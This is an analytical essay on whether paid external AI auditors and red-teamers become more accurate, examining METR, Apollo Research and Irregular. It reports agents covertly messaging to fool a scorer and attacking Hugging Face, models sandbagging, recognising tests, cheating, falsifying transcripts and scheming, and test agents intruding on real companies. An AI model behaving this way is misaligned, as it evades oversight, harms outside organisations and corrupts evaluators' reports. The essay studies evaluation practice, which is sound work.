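# Do external AI auditors and red-teamers paid by developers become more accurate over time?

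## Who tests AI models for pay, and what getting better would mean

External AI evaluators are people and organisations outside a developer that test its models or review its safety claims. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other companies bring them in mostly before a release, to learn whether a new model could help someone make a biological weapon, break into computer systems or deceive its supervisors. The system card, which a developer publishes with a model to report its safety tests, often summarises the findings. Many evaluators receive money, or something worth money, from the company whose product they evaluate.

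Paid testers include auditors, who judge whether a claim or practice meets a stated standard, and red-teamers, who try to make a model or its safeguards fail. Demand for both is growing. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) cites the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI and Illinois's SB 315, which requires large developers to hire an auditor every year. It also reports that the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit embedded evaluators, who work inside the developer with access to internal systems.

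Practice may not make these evaluators more accurate. They seldom learn whether a judgment was right, and the developers who pay them have an interest in what they conclude.

### The evaluators

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) estimated from public information that at the end of 2025, specialised non-profits and government institutes together employed only a few hundred people full-time to test the safety of the most capable models. METR, a non-profit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents, had between 21 and 50 staff, and Apollo Research, which mainly tests for deception, had 15 to 20. SecureBio assesses biological risks, and Transluce examines models' internal workings as well as their answers. Companies such as Irregular, Gray Swan and Haize Labs sell security tests and attacks on safeguards.

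Developers also recruit individuals, often for a single model. OpenAI asked a panel of biology experts to try their own scenarios on ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 and to score how much each model would help a novice. Government institutes are a useful comparison because taxpayers rather than developers fund them. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reports over 100 technical staff and £66 million a year in funding, and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has far fewer resources. Both need a developer's cooperation to see a model before release.

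Developers also want different things from outsiders. According to Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from the developers' own industry body, outsiders may confirm the developer's tests, apply different methods, or supply expertise that the developer lacks. A biologist who helps a company design a test is not making a claim that could be right or wrong, so accuracy matters mainly when an outsider checks the developer's conclusion or looks for faults in the model.

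*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), gives the best count of this activity. It lists every evaluation cited in 75 public system cards and matches each one to its evaluator and that evaluator's funders. Of the 519 evaluations it mapped, 68% were internal, meaning that the developer tested its own model. The same few outside organisations recur across developers, and in some cases a developer funds an organisation that helps evaluate it. Funding for these outside organisations comes from a small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources, and is more concentrated than chance would produce.

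That count covers only what developers and funders disclose, and disclosure is incomplete. Brundage and colleagues note that some system cards mention outside evaluators without naming them. The count also leaves out people who test public products uninvited. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* draws on 248 third-party sources on bias, privacy, labour and similar topics alone. But system cards are the natural place to look for evaluators with early access or a contract, and the cards show few of them.

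### Fees, credits, bounties and nothing

OpenAI states in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that it offers compensation to all its third-party assessors, and that some decline it, depending on their organisation's philosophy. The compensation may be direct payment, credits or other subsidies that cover the cost of running the models, or both. OpenAI says that no payment depends on the results. It also reviews and approves what assessors publish, to protect confidential information and check facts.

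The contract excerpts at the end of that post are stricter than the summary suggests. The evaluator's own work product and the terms of the agreement both count as confidential information. The evaluator may use the work for non-commercial research, but needs OpenAI's written approval before publishing or disclosing it. If a company can hold back a report, even for good reasons, anyone studying accuracy from published reports sees only a filtered sample of what evaluators concluded.

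A fee that does not depend on results removes the most direct incentive to soften a report, since an evaluator who finds a serious fault is paid the same as one who finds nothing. Evaluators may still have a reputational incentive, meaning that they act with future contracts in mind. Those contracts can depend on being thought accurate or on being thought agreeable, and the two can conflict. Brundage and colleagues point out that developers take part voluntarily and that access to future models depends on good relations, so evaluators may feel pressure to avoid findings that would put that access at risk. This is a reason for suspicion, but it does not show that any evaluator has softened a report.

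METR is funded by donations and a small contract with the European AI Office, and states that it has not accepted funding from AI companies. According to METR's *Featured Research*, it takes no compensation for its risk assessments. It does use significant amounts of free tokens, the units by which developers meter use of their models. Its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, wrote in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes* that METR was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives" and gave free model access as an example, including access for research unconnected to any particular evaluation. She also said then that METR was open to donations from individual employees of AI companies, within limits, but its current policy rules those out.

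Philanthropy on this scale is possible, at least for some organizations. Epoch AI's *Our funding* lists $22.7 million in general support in October 2026 from one grantmaker, Coefficient Giving, to a non-profit that measures AI progress. An organization that relies on one large donor is still dependent, though a donor outside the industry has less reason to want a flattering result.

Unlike all of these, a bounty pays per fault. The developer sets a task, such as getting past a safeguard, and pays whoever succeeds. Bounty hunters are rewarded for finding faults, so they have little reason to report that a safeguard held. They learn quickly which of their claims the developer accepts, but nothing about the faults they overlooked unless another hunter is paid for finding them.

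Individual evaluators also have career concerns, meaning that what future employers might infer from their work affects how they do it. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, list ways an evaluator can become dependent on a developer: regular contracts from a single company, shares that a former employee cannot yet sell, and later jobs at a company the evaluator once assessed. They propose a common fund to which developers would contribute perhaps 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI. They estimate that a top company would contribute roughly $10 million to $50 million. The fund would choose and pay the evaluators, which would weaken their link to the companies they assess. But an evaluator would still need a company's permission to see its model, and might still want to work there.

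### Scoring a probability, a fault report and an opinion

Showing that an evaluator has become more accurate requires a track record of judgments, each recorded before the outcome was known and later compared with it. The method of comparison depends on what the evaluator delivered.

Probabilities are the easiest to score. Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a tester says "70%" on twenty occasions and the event follows on fourteen of them, the tester is calibrated at that level. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between stated probabilities *p* and outcomes *o*, coded 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

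Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)²

A lower score is better. Suppose a tester puts the chance that outside users will break each of four safeguards within a month at 90%, 70%, 20% and 10%, and users break only the safeguard rated at 90%. The squared errors are 0.01, 0.49, 0.04 and 0.01, so the score, which is their average, is about 0.14. Answering "50%" every time would score 0.25. Answering "25%" every time would be perfectly calibrated, since one safeguard in four did break, but it would still score 0.19 because it gives the weak safeguard the same probability as the sound ones. Organisers of forecasting tournaments use this score, and some have trained participants to improve theirs.

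Measuring the accuracy of a fault report takes two numbers, one for misses and one for false alarms. A miss is a real fault that the evaluator did not report, and a false alarm is a reported fault that was not there. If a model has ten real faults and a red-teamer reports nine faults, eight of them real, the red-teamer has a miss rate of 20%, and one report in nine is a false alarm. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) applies the same distinction to tests of what a model can do, where evaluators may fail to detect a dangerous capability or may overestimate one.

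Misses and false alarms have to be considered together. A red-teamer can miss fewer problems by reporting every oddity, which raises more false alarms, or can raise fewer false alarms by reporting only what is beyond dispute, which misses more problems. Either change only moves the threshold for reporting and takes no new skill. Payment could cause such a change, since a bounty rewards reporting and the wish to keep a client may discourage it. Evidence that a red-teamer had become better at telling real problems from harmless oddities would be a fall in misses with no rise in false alarms, or a fall in false alarms with no rise in misses.

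Evaluators also give opinions, typically some version of "risk is low". This is often what a reader of a system card most wants to know, but it is the hardest output to score because it includes no probability and usually no event or date. Even a run of releases without a disaster barely helps distinguish a good evaluator from a complacent one. If an evaluator calls ten models low-risk, the chance that none causes a disaster is about 99% when the true risk is 0.1% per model, and still about 60% when it is 5%, which few people would call low.

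One fix is to restate the opinion as the probability that a defined event will happen by a given date. Another is to have a second evaluator redo the review, much as someone doing a back-check independently repeats a sample of an auditor's measurements. A second review can expose bad reasoning, but two reviewers who agree may have made the same mistake. UK AISI, a government tester, considers the science still too new for independent evaluations to certify a system as safe. Participants in a discussion that UK AISI wrote up added that some evaluations do not measure risk and only record a model's performance on a public benchmark.

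### Four reasons a record might improve

Learning is one of four processes that can lower an evaluator's miss rate from one year to the next. It means that the same people, testing comparable models with comparable access, now catch faults they would once have missed.

One is selection, a rise in a group's average accuracy because weaker members leave. If two of four red-teamers miss 10% of faults and the other two miss 30%, the average is 20%. If developers stop hiring the weaker pair, the average drops to 10%, even though neither remaining red-teamer has improved. This would be welcome, but it depends on developers knowing who is weak and wanting to hire the strong. Frontier Model Forum says that outside methods vary in quality and that developers must choose assessors carefully. Brundage and colleagues worry that companies will shop for a favourable auditor, and they ask for standard terms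 to prevent it. Selecting evaluators for agreeableness could make the group less accurate.

Better tools or access can also make evaluators more accurate, even if their skill hasn't improved. Many evaluators have only black-box access, meaning that they send a model questions and read its answers. Deeper access lets them inspect the model's internal activity or retrain it to bring out hidden abilities. Charnock and colleagues argue that both kinds of error should shrink as evaluators get more access, information and time. They note that evaluators sometimes get little time, as when Apollo Research and UK AISI had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. OpenAI gave some GPT-5 testers versions with fewer safeguards and let several organisations read the model's written reasoning.

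Evaluators may also use tests that someone else developed. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* distinguishes four sources of tests: governments, governments working with contractors, third parties funded by grants, and the AI companies. A good new test from any of them improves the results of everyone who uses it, including evaluators who have not become more skilled.

Finally, the task may have become easier, which can greatly improve a Brier score without any gain in skill. If a forecaster always predicts the average frequency of the event, their score improves from 0.25 when half of all safeguards break to 0.09 when one in ten breaks. A fair comparison therefore measures each year's score against the score from always predicting that year's average frequency.

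In AI, the evaluators' job may well be getting harder. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) says that many earlier evaluations treated models like chatbots and asked them questions as a user would. Evaluators now also face agents that use tools and work for hours, so they could be improving even if their miss rate stays flat. The early work is also an awkward baseline because METR described its first pre-release evaluations as informal pilots without formal arrangements, in a statement reproduced in *Clarifying METR's auditing role*.

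Separating these causes requires records of the conditions of each test. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* asks assessors to disclose the system they tested, its tools, the methods they used to draw out its abilities, their resources and their checks on the results. *Audit Cards* (2025) proposes a similar checklist that adds the auditor's identity and the review process, and it examines how thoroughly 24 existing evaluation reports supplied such information. These disclosures don't measure accuracy, but they would let a later researcher distinguish a better evaluator from one who had better access during the test.

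### When practice teaches

Psychologists have a fairly settled account of when experience produces skill. Daniel Kahneman, who studied errors of judgment, and Gary Klein, who studied firefighters' good instincts, began with opposing views but came to agree. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they named two requirements. The environment must be regular enough for some cues to reliably predict outcomes, and the person must have long practice with prompt, unambiguous feedback. When either is missing, experience tends to make people more confident but not more accurate.

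The relevant feedback is outcome feedback, which is information the evaluator later receives about whether a judgment was right. In *Educating Intuition* (2001), Robin Hogarth called settings that provide accurate outcome feedback "kind" and those that provide misleading feedback "wicked". His best-known example of a wicked setting, taken from the physician Lewis Thomas, is an early twentieth-century doctor with a gift for predicting which patients would develop typhoid. The doctor felt patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, so he infected them, and each confirmed prediction made him trust his judgment more.

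Part of a red-teamer's job offers a kind environment for learning. The model either gives up the forbidden instructions or refuses within seconds, and the red-teamer can try a hundred variations in a morning. This probably builds real skill at breaking models, though the cues are not fully regular because a trick that works on this year's model may fail on the next. Feedback on misses is much poorer. A red-teamer who finds nothing cannot tell whether the safeguard is sound or the search was poor. The Frontier Model Forum concedes that even expert teams may miss new methods of attack and that the most dangerous ones may surface only after release.

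For an auditor who gives an opinion on risk, both conditions look weak. The events are rare and may take years to happen. The auditor's judgment also changes the outcome. If an auditor warns of a fault and the developer repairs it or withholds the model, the harm never happens, and nobody can tell from the record whether the warning was right or needless. This is a milder version of the typhoid doctor's problem, except that nobody can see in which direction the auditor erred.

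Kahneman and Klein also observed that professionals can be expert at some parts of their job and poor at others without noticing where their expertise ends. One of their examples was financial auditors, who are good with hard data such as money owed by customers but less good with signs of fraud. An AI evaluator could likewise become very good at finding ways past a safeguard without getting any better at judging how much danger the safeguard's failure would cause, and a single accuracy figure would not show the difference.

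### How much evidence a trend would need

Even with perfect records, small numbers would be a problem. Suppose an evaluator's miss rate has truly fallen from 20% to 10%, a halving that any client would notice if it could see it. How many faults must someone check before the fall stands out from luck? The usual conventions are 80% power, which means detecting a real change four times in five, and a 5% significance level, which means accepting a one-in-twenty chance of announcing a change where there was none. For two periods of equal size, the number of faults in each is

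n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ is 0.20, p₂ is 0.10 and p̄, their average, is 0.15. The answer is about 199 faults in each period, or nearly 400 altogether. These have to be real faults whose existence somebody established independently, whether or not the evaluator reported them. The verdict then rests on the difference between roughly 40 misses in the earlier period and 20 in the later one.

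If 68% of the 519 evaluations in the ICML mapping were internal, about 166 came from all outside evaluators combined. Even on the generous assumption that each yielded one checked fault, an analyst who split them into two periods of 83 would have only about a 44% chance of detecting a fall in the miss rate from 20% to 10%. For an 80% chance, the miss rate would have to fall to about 5.5%.

The comparison is rough because evaluations and faults are different units, and one red-teaming exercise can turn up dozens of faults. But few of the 166 evaluations have any known right answer. Faults in the same model also tend to be caught or missed together, so each one provides less evidence. With five faults per model and a modest correlation of 0.1 between them, the requirement rises from 199 to about 279 faults in each period.

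A single evaluator that publishes a handful of assessments a year will not get close to such figures by waiting for events. A planted-fault test, in which the organisers build in the faults and so know the right answers, is quicker. It can supply hundreds of checked faults in a few weeks and hold access and difficulty constant, but it only tests people on faults that somebody thought to plant.

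## METR and Apollo Research: published assessments compared with later events

METR and Apollo Research come closest to having a track record because both publish dated findings about named models. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 model reports from March 2023 to September 2026, 12 of them in partnership with a developer. Apollo Research's *A Science of Scheming* lists 16 assessments for system cards from August 2024 to July 2026, 12 of them on OpenAI models. Neither list pairs findings with later events, so scoring their accuracy requires matching the judgments with later incidents and tests, which is possible for few of them.

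### Money and permission

METR, whose donors include UK AISI, takes no fees from AI companies but needs them to provide free tokens. In summer 2026 two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, another non-profit that studies loss of control, investigated an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the team took no payment from OpenAI but used roughly $400,000 of free credits.

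Apollo Research's *18-month update* (2024) lists income from philanthropic grants and from commercial contracts with governments and frontier AI companies, but gives no amounts. At the time, Apollo had about nine months of spending in reserve and its leaders spent much of their time on fundraising, so a developer's contract probably mattered to it. Apollo also helped developers design tests and advised them on their safety frameworks. In 2025 Apollo, which assesses OpenAI's models, worked with OpenAI on a training method for reducing scheming, which is the covert pursuit of goals the developer did not intend.

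METR has mostly measured what agents can do, while Apollo looks for deception. Although METR is unpaid, comparing its accuracy with Apollo's would therefore not isolate the effect of payment.

Refusing fees also leaves other pressures in place. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR admitted that it had held back some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. Any of the four developers in that exercise could have left silently. In its June report on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) wrote that OpenAI's review had changed neither the report's conclusions nor its tone. Two months later, in the Hugging Face report, METR acknowledged editing emphasis and tone after OpenAI's comments. METR stands by its conclusions in both reports. But a count of METR's misses based on its published reports would include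 faults that METR saw and left out.

### A forecast with a date on it

METR's main measure of an AI agent's ability is its 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the agent completes on half its attempts. In August 2025, METR used this measure to assess GPT-5 and concluded that further incremental development was very unlikely to lead to AI that speeds up AI researchers more than tenfold, or to AI that can acquire the resources to run on its own and evade shutdown. "Incremental" meant a gain no larger than the one from OpenAI's earlier o3 model to GPT-5. This made the claim almost impossible to refute, because if a dangerous model had followed, METR could have replied that the gain was too large to be incremental.

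METR noticed the circularity itself, and in its November 2025 report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max it replaced the condition with a period of six months. It resampled its past data many times, each time estimating both the new model's horizon and the growth rate of OpenAI's models. It started each projection 60 days early to allow for unreleased models inside OpenAI. The 97.5th percentile of the results gave a worst-case horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. METR thought most reasonable ways of doing the calculation would give less than 20 hours, and that a model at that level would still be too weak to cause either danger.

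The forecast seems to have held. OpenAI reports that METR measured GPT-5.4, a model from March 2026, at about 6 hours, or roughly 13 hours if successes that came from cheating are counted. Even the higher figure is just below the bound. But METR had changed its set of tasks, and nobody outside OpenAI can check the unreleased models that the forecast covered. The forecast also concerned only OpenAI, so a jump by a rival would not have counted against it. And a bound that should fail only once in forty forecasts takes dozens of forecasts to test, because a much less careful forecaster would probably also have got a single one right.

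METR also judged that the overall risk of an AI takeover from OpenAI's on-trend agents was "very low" for six months. This judgment is even harder to score. No takeover happened in those six months, but that would have been likely even if the risk had been far higher. METR also excluded breaks in the trend from its claim, so the claim did not cover some possible bad outcomes.

The conditions METR worked under make it harder to judge how much credit it deserves. METR received an early version of the model on 4 November. On 12 November OpenAI warned that a bug might have affected the version under test, and two days later METR sent OpenAI a preliminary report with results gathered after the warning. METR also relied on assurances from OpenAI without verifying them, including that training had not pushed the model to hide its reasoning and that OpenAI had shared any technique known to improve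 performance drastically. If one of these assurances had been false, METR's conclusion might have been wrong for reasons unrelated to its skill.

### The right answer on the wrong evidence

In May 2026 METR (2026) published a review of part of Anthropic's February risk report. Anthropic had argued that its model Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of catastrophe through the automation of research. METR agreed with the conclusion but rejected the argument. It objected that Anthropic's survey of its own staff had a small sample and coarse questions, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on Anthropic's original evidence alone.

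An outsider can check METR's finding about the miscounted answer, since the answer was either missing or not. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report in line with its review. METR's agreement on risk is less useful for a track record, because METR based it partly on events in the three months after the model's release, including the absence of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any key field. Waiting for such evidence is sensible if the aim is to be right about Opus 4.6, but a judgment made this way gives little indication of whether METR would have been right in February.

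### The Hugging Face attack

In its Frontier Risk Report, METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It concluded that agents there plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", sets of agents that run autonomously without human knowledge or permission. METR thought the agents could not make such deployments highly robust, but expected robustness to rise substantially in the following months.

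In July, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Some tasks were impossible by mistake, and agents given these began looking for ways to fool the automated scorer. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents, but they discovered that they could leave messages for one another through a shared store of software packages. METR found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

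This seems to support METR's May judgment, but only partly. OpenAI had knowingly launched the agents but had not permitted them to communicate or carry out the attack. It is also hard to call 700 agents "small". The evidence on robustness is mixed. Activity fell after many agents' runs ended on 12 July, but Redwood Research notes that a related compromise of OpenAI's own systems continued past 13 July. Because METR used words such as "plausibly" and "substantially", it could claim success across a wide range of outcomes. Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, later wrote in Planned Obsolescence, in a personal capacity, about what had surprised her in the case. METR lists a second risk assessment exercise for August to October 2026, which could test the expectation about robustness more directly.

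METR's June report on GPT-5.6 Sol held up less well. METR had seen the model cheat and conceal misbehaviour, and called it "a reassuring sign" that OpenAI had noticed and shared such incidents. METR reasoned that if OpenAI could catch these, it would probably also catch more worrying tendencies, such as systematic power-seeking. METR published the report on 26 June, and the attack on Hugging Face began on 11 July. Redwood estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5% of the activity. More awkwardly for METR, OpenAI's agents had been using unsanctioned message boards during training since May, before METR wrote its report.

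That weakens METR's reason for comfort but does not refute its conclusion, because the agents were trying to pass an impossible test and the investigators did not describe an attempt to gain power. It also matters when OpenAI noticed the boards and what it told METR in June, but the August investigation excluded both the earlier training incidents and OpenAI's handling of the affair. METR's June reasoning is also hard to prove wrong. METR found overt misbehaviour reassuring, but added that much less misbehaviour in future models could make it more worried, because they might have learned to hide it. Both views can be correct, but testing them requires another way to find hidden misbehaviour, and METR wrote that this requires deep access to a developer's internal systems.

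The August investigation shows how quickly auditors can correct an error when they have access. METR's team spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI invited it back after its first two draft reports raised questions about how the data was compiled and whether it was complete. Until the third visit, the investigators thought "PHASEONE", a word that recurred in the messages, meant a stage of a project, but it was the name of an agent. They corrected this because they had more data and people to ask, so the correction doesn't require that their skill grew over those weeks. They also relied heavily on AI agents, which they called often unreliable, to read about 1,300 very long transcripts. Roughly 7% of the evaluated transcripts contained small falsifications by the agents under investigation.

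### Apollo's findings in system cards

In August 2024, Apollo Research judged GPT-4o unlikely to be capable of catastrophic scheming. A month later, it found that OpenAI's o1-preview had the basic abilities for simple scheming and sometimes faked good behaviour during tests. In December, it reported that several leading models would scheme when researchers strongly pushed them towards a goal. It then dropped its general argument that models were unable to scheme and recommended monitoring the written reasoning of the most capable models.

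This was a sensible change of mind about newer models, and it does not make the GPT-4o judgment wrong, but the evidence behind that judgment is more doubtful. Apollo had tested GPT-4o on 14 tasks covering self-awareness, reasoning about others' beliefs and scheming. According to the title of a research note Apollo published later, its "scheming precursor evals", which test abilities thought to come before scheming, had limited power to predict results on its tests of scheming. If some of the GPT-4o tasks were precursor tests, as their description suggests, Apollo may have reached a correct verdict on weak evidence. Publishing the note was still good practice, because Apollo compared one of its methods with a later result and reported a disappointing answer.

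Since then Apollo's conclusions have become harder to check against later events. In late 2025 it still made absolute claims, for example that GPT-5.2 was unlikely to be capable of causing catastrophic harm through scheming. Its summaries for GPT-5.5 in April 2026 and GPT-5.6 Sol in July were comparative, saying it had found no evidence of substantially higher risk than in the baseline models. A comparative claim can be true of each model in a series while the risk keeps rising, if each increase is small. Apollo had already reported in February that GPT-5.3-Codex scored almost perfectly on Apollo's tests of sabotaging AI research, which makes those tests poor at showing whether the next model is more dangerous.

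Apollo published its finding about GPT-5.6 Sol on 9 July, in the middle of the Hugging Face affair, but the attack does not settle whether the finding was right. The 5% figure is a share of the total activity, some of which came from a highly persistent internal model that is not on Apollo's list. Without knowing how many of the agents ran on each model, nobody can say whether GPT-5.6 Sol was more or less prone to join in than its predecessors would have been.

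In May 2025, Apollo found that an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4 engaged in strategic deception more than any other leading model it had studied. Anthropic could keep training the model before release and may have fixed the problem, so better behaviour by the released version would not show that the warning was a false alarm.

In February 2026, Apollo declined to provide any formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. An evaluator that abstains when its evidence is poor will have a higher average accuracy because it has dropped the hard cases. Abstaining may reflect good judgment, but a fair record has to count abstentions alongside verdicts.

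### What METR's corrections show

METR's revisions to its time horizons provide better evidence of learning, because the same organisation re-evaluated the same models with better methods. In January 2026, METR enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks and recalculated the horizons (METR, 2026). GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, while those of two versions of the much older GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. On the old suite, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's horizon was only about 18% longer than GPT-5's, so changing the suite moved the estimates far more than switching to the newer model had.

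In March, METR (2026) reported a mistake in how it fitted its curve of success against task length. The mistake was in the regularisation, a statistical penalty that keeps a fitted curve from following noise. Fixing it cut the estimated horizons of recent models by up to 20% and affected older models less. In January, METR had revised its estimates for recent models upwards. Revisions in both directions are mildly reassuring, because an organisation that adjusted its method to suit a preferred story would be less likely to make them.

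It is unclear whether the estimates are now more accurate, because only 5 of the 31 longest tasks in the new suite had a measured human completion time, and the rest relied on estimated times. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers the winter, already described the enlarged suite as nearly saturated, meaning that few of its tasks were still too hard for the best models.

Cheating then became the larger problem. METR normally scores a run as a failure if the agent exploits a bug or breaks the rules of the task. How much this decision matters has grown with each of three OpenAI models:

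| Model | Horizon with cheating disallowed | Horizon with cheating counted as success | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 2 h 42 min | 3 h 50 min | 1.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | about 6 h | about 13 h | about 2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | about 11.3 h | more than 270 h | more than 23 |

For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR also calculated an estimate without the cheating runs. This gave 71 hours, with a 95% interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work at the upper end. METR called none of the three estimates robust. Even its standard method was less precise than before, despite the larger suite. The top of the interval was under five times the bottom for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and eight times the bottom for GPT-5.6 Sol.

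Saying "we can't tell" is accurate, and better than false precision. In January, METR (2026) published a warning from one of the main researchers behind its time-horizon work, who thought many people overstated the precision of the measurements. But METR still concluded in June that GPT-5.6 Sol's abilities were not significantly beyond the state of the art. Because its own measurement had weakened, it had to rely more on the developer, and it based this conclusion on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied.

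### When a model recognises the test

An evaluator can become more skilled and still miss more faults if models learn to recognise tests and behave well during them. Suppose a red-teamer catches 80% of the faults a model displays, and the model recognises the test and hides its faults 10% of the time. The red-teamer catches 72% of all faults (0.80 × 0.90) and misses 28%. A few years later, the red-teamer catches 95% of displayed faults, but the model hides its faults 52% of the time. The red-teamer now catches about 46% of all faults (0.95 × 0.48) and misses 54%.

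Apollo told GPT-5.5 that high scores might lead OpenAI to block its release or make it unlearn abilities, then watched for sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 still answered almost everything correctly, but its reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs of recognising an alignment test in 52% of these samples and in none of the comparison samples. Recognising the test doesn't mean the model hid anything, but it makes good behaviour less informative, because the evaluator can no longer assume that the model would act the same way unobserved.

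Other models show the same pattern. Apollo Research found strong recognition of evaluations and sandbagging in a snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5. In May 2026, it recorded its highest recognition rate so far in Meta's Muse Spark. METR expected GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to identify METR's tasks as evaluations fairly easily.

Evaluators have responded by reading the models' written reasoning. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) credits an automated review of GPT-5's reasoning with helping to show that strategic underperformance, or sandbagging, was unlikely. In METR's tests, a monitor built on GPT-5 caught 95% of known cases of cheating by other models. It flagged 27 of 385 GPT-5.1-Codex-Max runs, and METR's staff confirmed 14, so nearly half the flags were false alarms. A similar monitor caught 79% of artificial examples of sandbagging, but staff rejected all seven of the GPT-5.1-Codex-Max runs it flagged.

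These are actual error rates, which are scarce in this field. They describe how an automated tool performed at one point in time, on faults that METR already knew about or had invented. They would not reveal a model that kept its intentions out of its written reasoning, so METR treats OpenAI's promise not to train against that reasoning as part of its evidence.

### The lessons OpenAI drew

In its May 2026 playbook, OpenAI asks evaluators to state what claim a test supports and to check for five distortions: cheating, sandbagging, refusal of tasks the model could have done, exposure to the answers during training, and broken tasks. Broken tasks are common enough to affect results. When METR removed seven faulty tasks from its November evaluation, the estimated time horizon of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max rose by about 28%.

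Much of the playbook concerns the harness, the software that gives a model its tools and keeps track of its work. A weak harness or a small token budget can make a capable model look harmless. In one UK AISI test, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at 100 million. OpenAI now asks outside evaluators who test its models' abilities to run at least a baseline through Codex, its own coding agent.

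METR's experience suggests that testing a model with its developer's own harness is a minimum, and that evaluators also need to develop their own. In its November checks, METR measured a time horizon of less than an hour for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max with OpenAI's Codex harness, against 2 hours 42 minutes with the harness METR had refined over time. The comparison was preliminary and used somewhat different sets of tasks, and METR suspected that OpenAI had designed Codex for other kinds of work. Still, an evaluator that relied only on the developer's tool could have badly underestimated the model.

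OpenAI also says that METR and Apollo have had access to reasoning traces in its evaluations since GPT-5, so any improvement in their judgments after August 2025 could come from better access.

These lessons are about running a valid test, and the playbook does not report how often outside evaluators' conclusions proved right. OpenAI leaves open how outsiders should evaluate misalignment, which is most of what Apollo does. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, argues in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that evaluations are becoming less accurate as AI systems grow more complex, because each added component is another source of variation. NPR reported no figures to support this. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, who chairs an industry group of evaluators, considers evaluators' results among the best available evidence about the safety of AI models, which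 could be true even if those results are becoming less accurate.

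## Irregular and the 2026 cyber tests that reached real companies

Irregular sells security tests to AI developers, and its errors became public, which is rare for an evaluator. During 2026, models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI broke into the systems of real organisations while taking tests that Irregular had built. The test systems were mistakenly connected to the internet. The fault existed by January, but nobody noticed it until late July.

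### A commercial tester and its clients

Irregular, formerly Pattern Labs, is based in Tel Aviv. According to ComplexDiscovery, it raised $80 million in September 2025 at a reported valuation of $450 million, and its clients include OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of ‘misconfigurations’* noted that Irregular's website also lists Google. Irregular tests its own customers' models, and a firm with a few very large clients has a strong reason to keep them, even if its fees do not depend on results. Its access to developers is also part of what attracts investors. Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’* quotes Sequoia Capital, which co-led the 2025 round, praising the "unprecedented access" that Irregular gets by embedding itself inside developers.

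The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to find hidden information on a simulated network. Developers switch off some of the model's safeguards for these tests to measure its raw ability. Irregular's August 2026 account, *Addressing Recent Incidents*, describes running thousands of simulations on several models before a release, usually within 48 to 72 hours.

### Six months without feedback

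On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that a test it was running itself had accidentally led its agents to attack Hugging Face. In response, Anthropic halted all its cyber tests on 23 July and began searching its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes Anthropic's review of 141,006 test runs. By the day after the review began, Anthropic had found three incidents in Irregular's test environment, the earliest from April. It told Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July. Anthropic reached two of the three organisations before it published its findings, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

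Irregular then told its other clients about incidents in their tests. On 29 July it told OpenAI that one of OpenAI's models had exploited a real website that shared its name with a fictional target (OpenAI, 2026). In late July it told Google about a May test in which Gemini entered three companies' systems, according to TechRadar's *Google’s Gemini hacked three companies during Irregular AI ‘capture-the-flag’ testing*. Meta disclosed a breach on 5 August and confirmed that it happened during an Irregular test.

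OpenAI's post of 4 August also covered an incident at a second tester, UK AISI, that did not involve Irregular. UK AISI had deliberately connected its test to the internet so that agents could download tools as a real attacker would. It had named the networks the agents could attack but had not told them what they were allowed to do on the internet. It counted 19 events outside the permitted scope, two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest by another developer's model.

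| Developer | Tester | When it happened | How the developer learned of it | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
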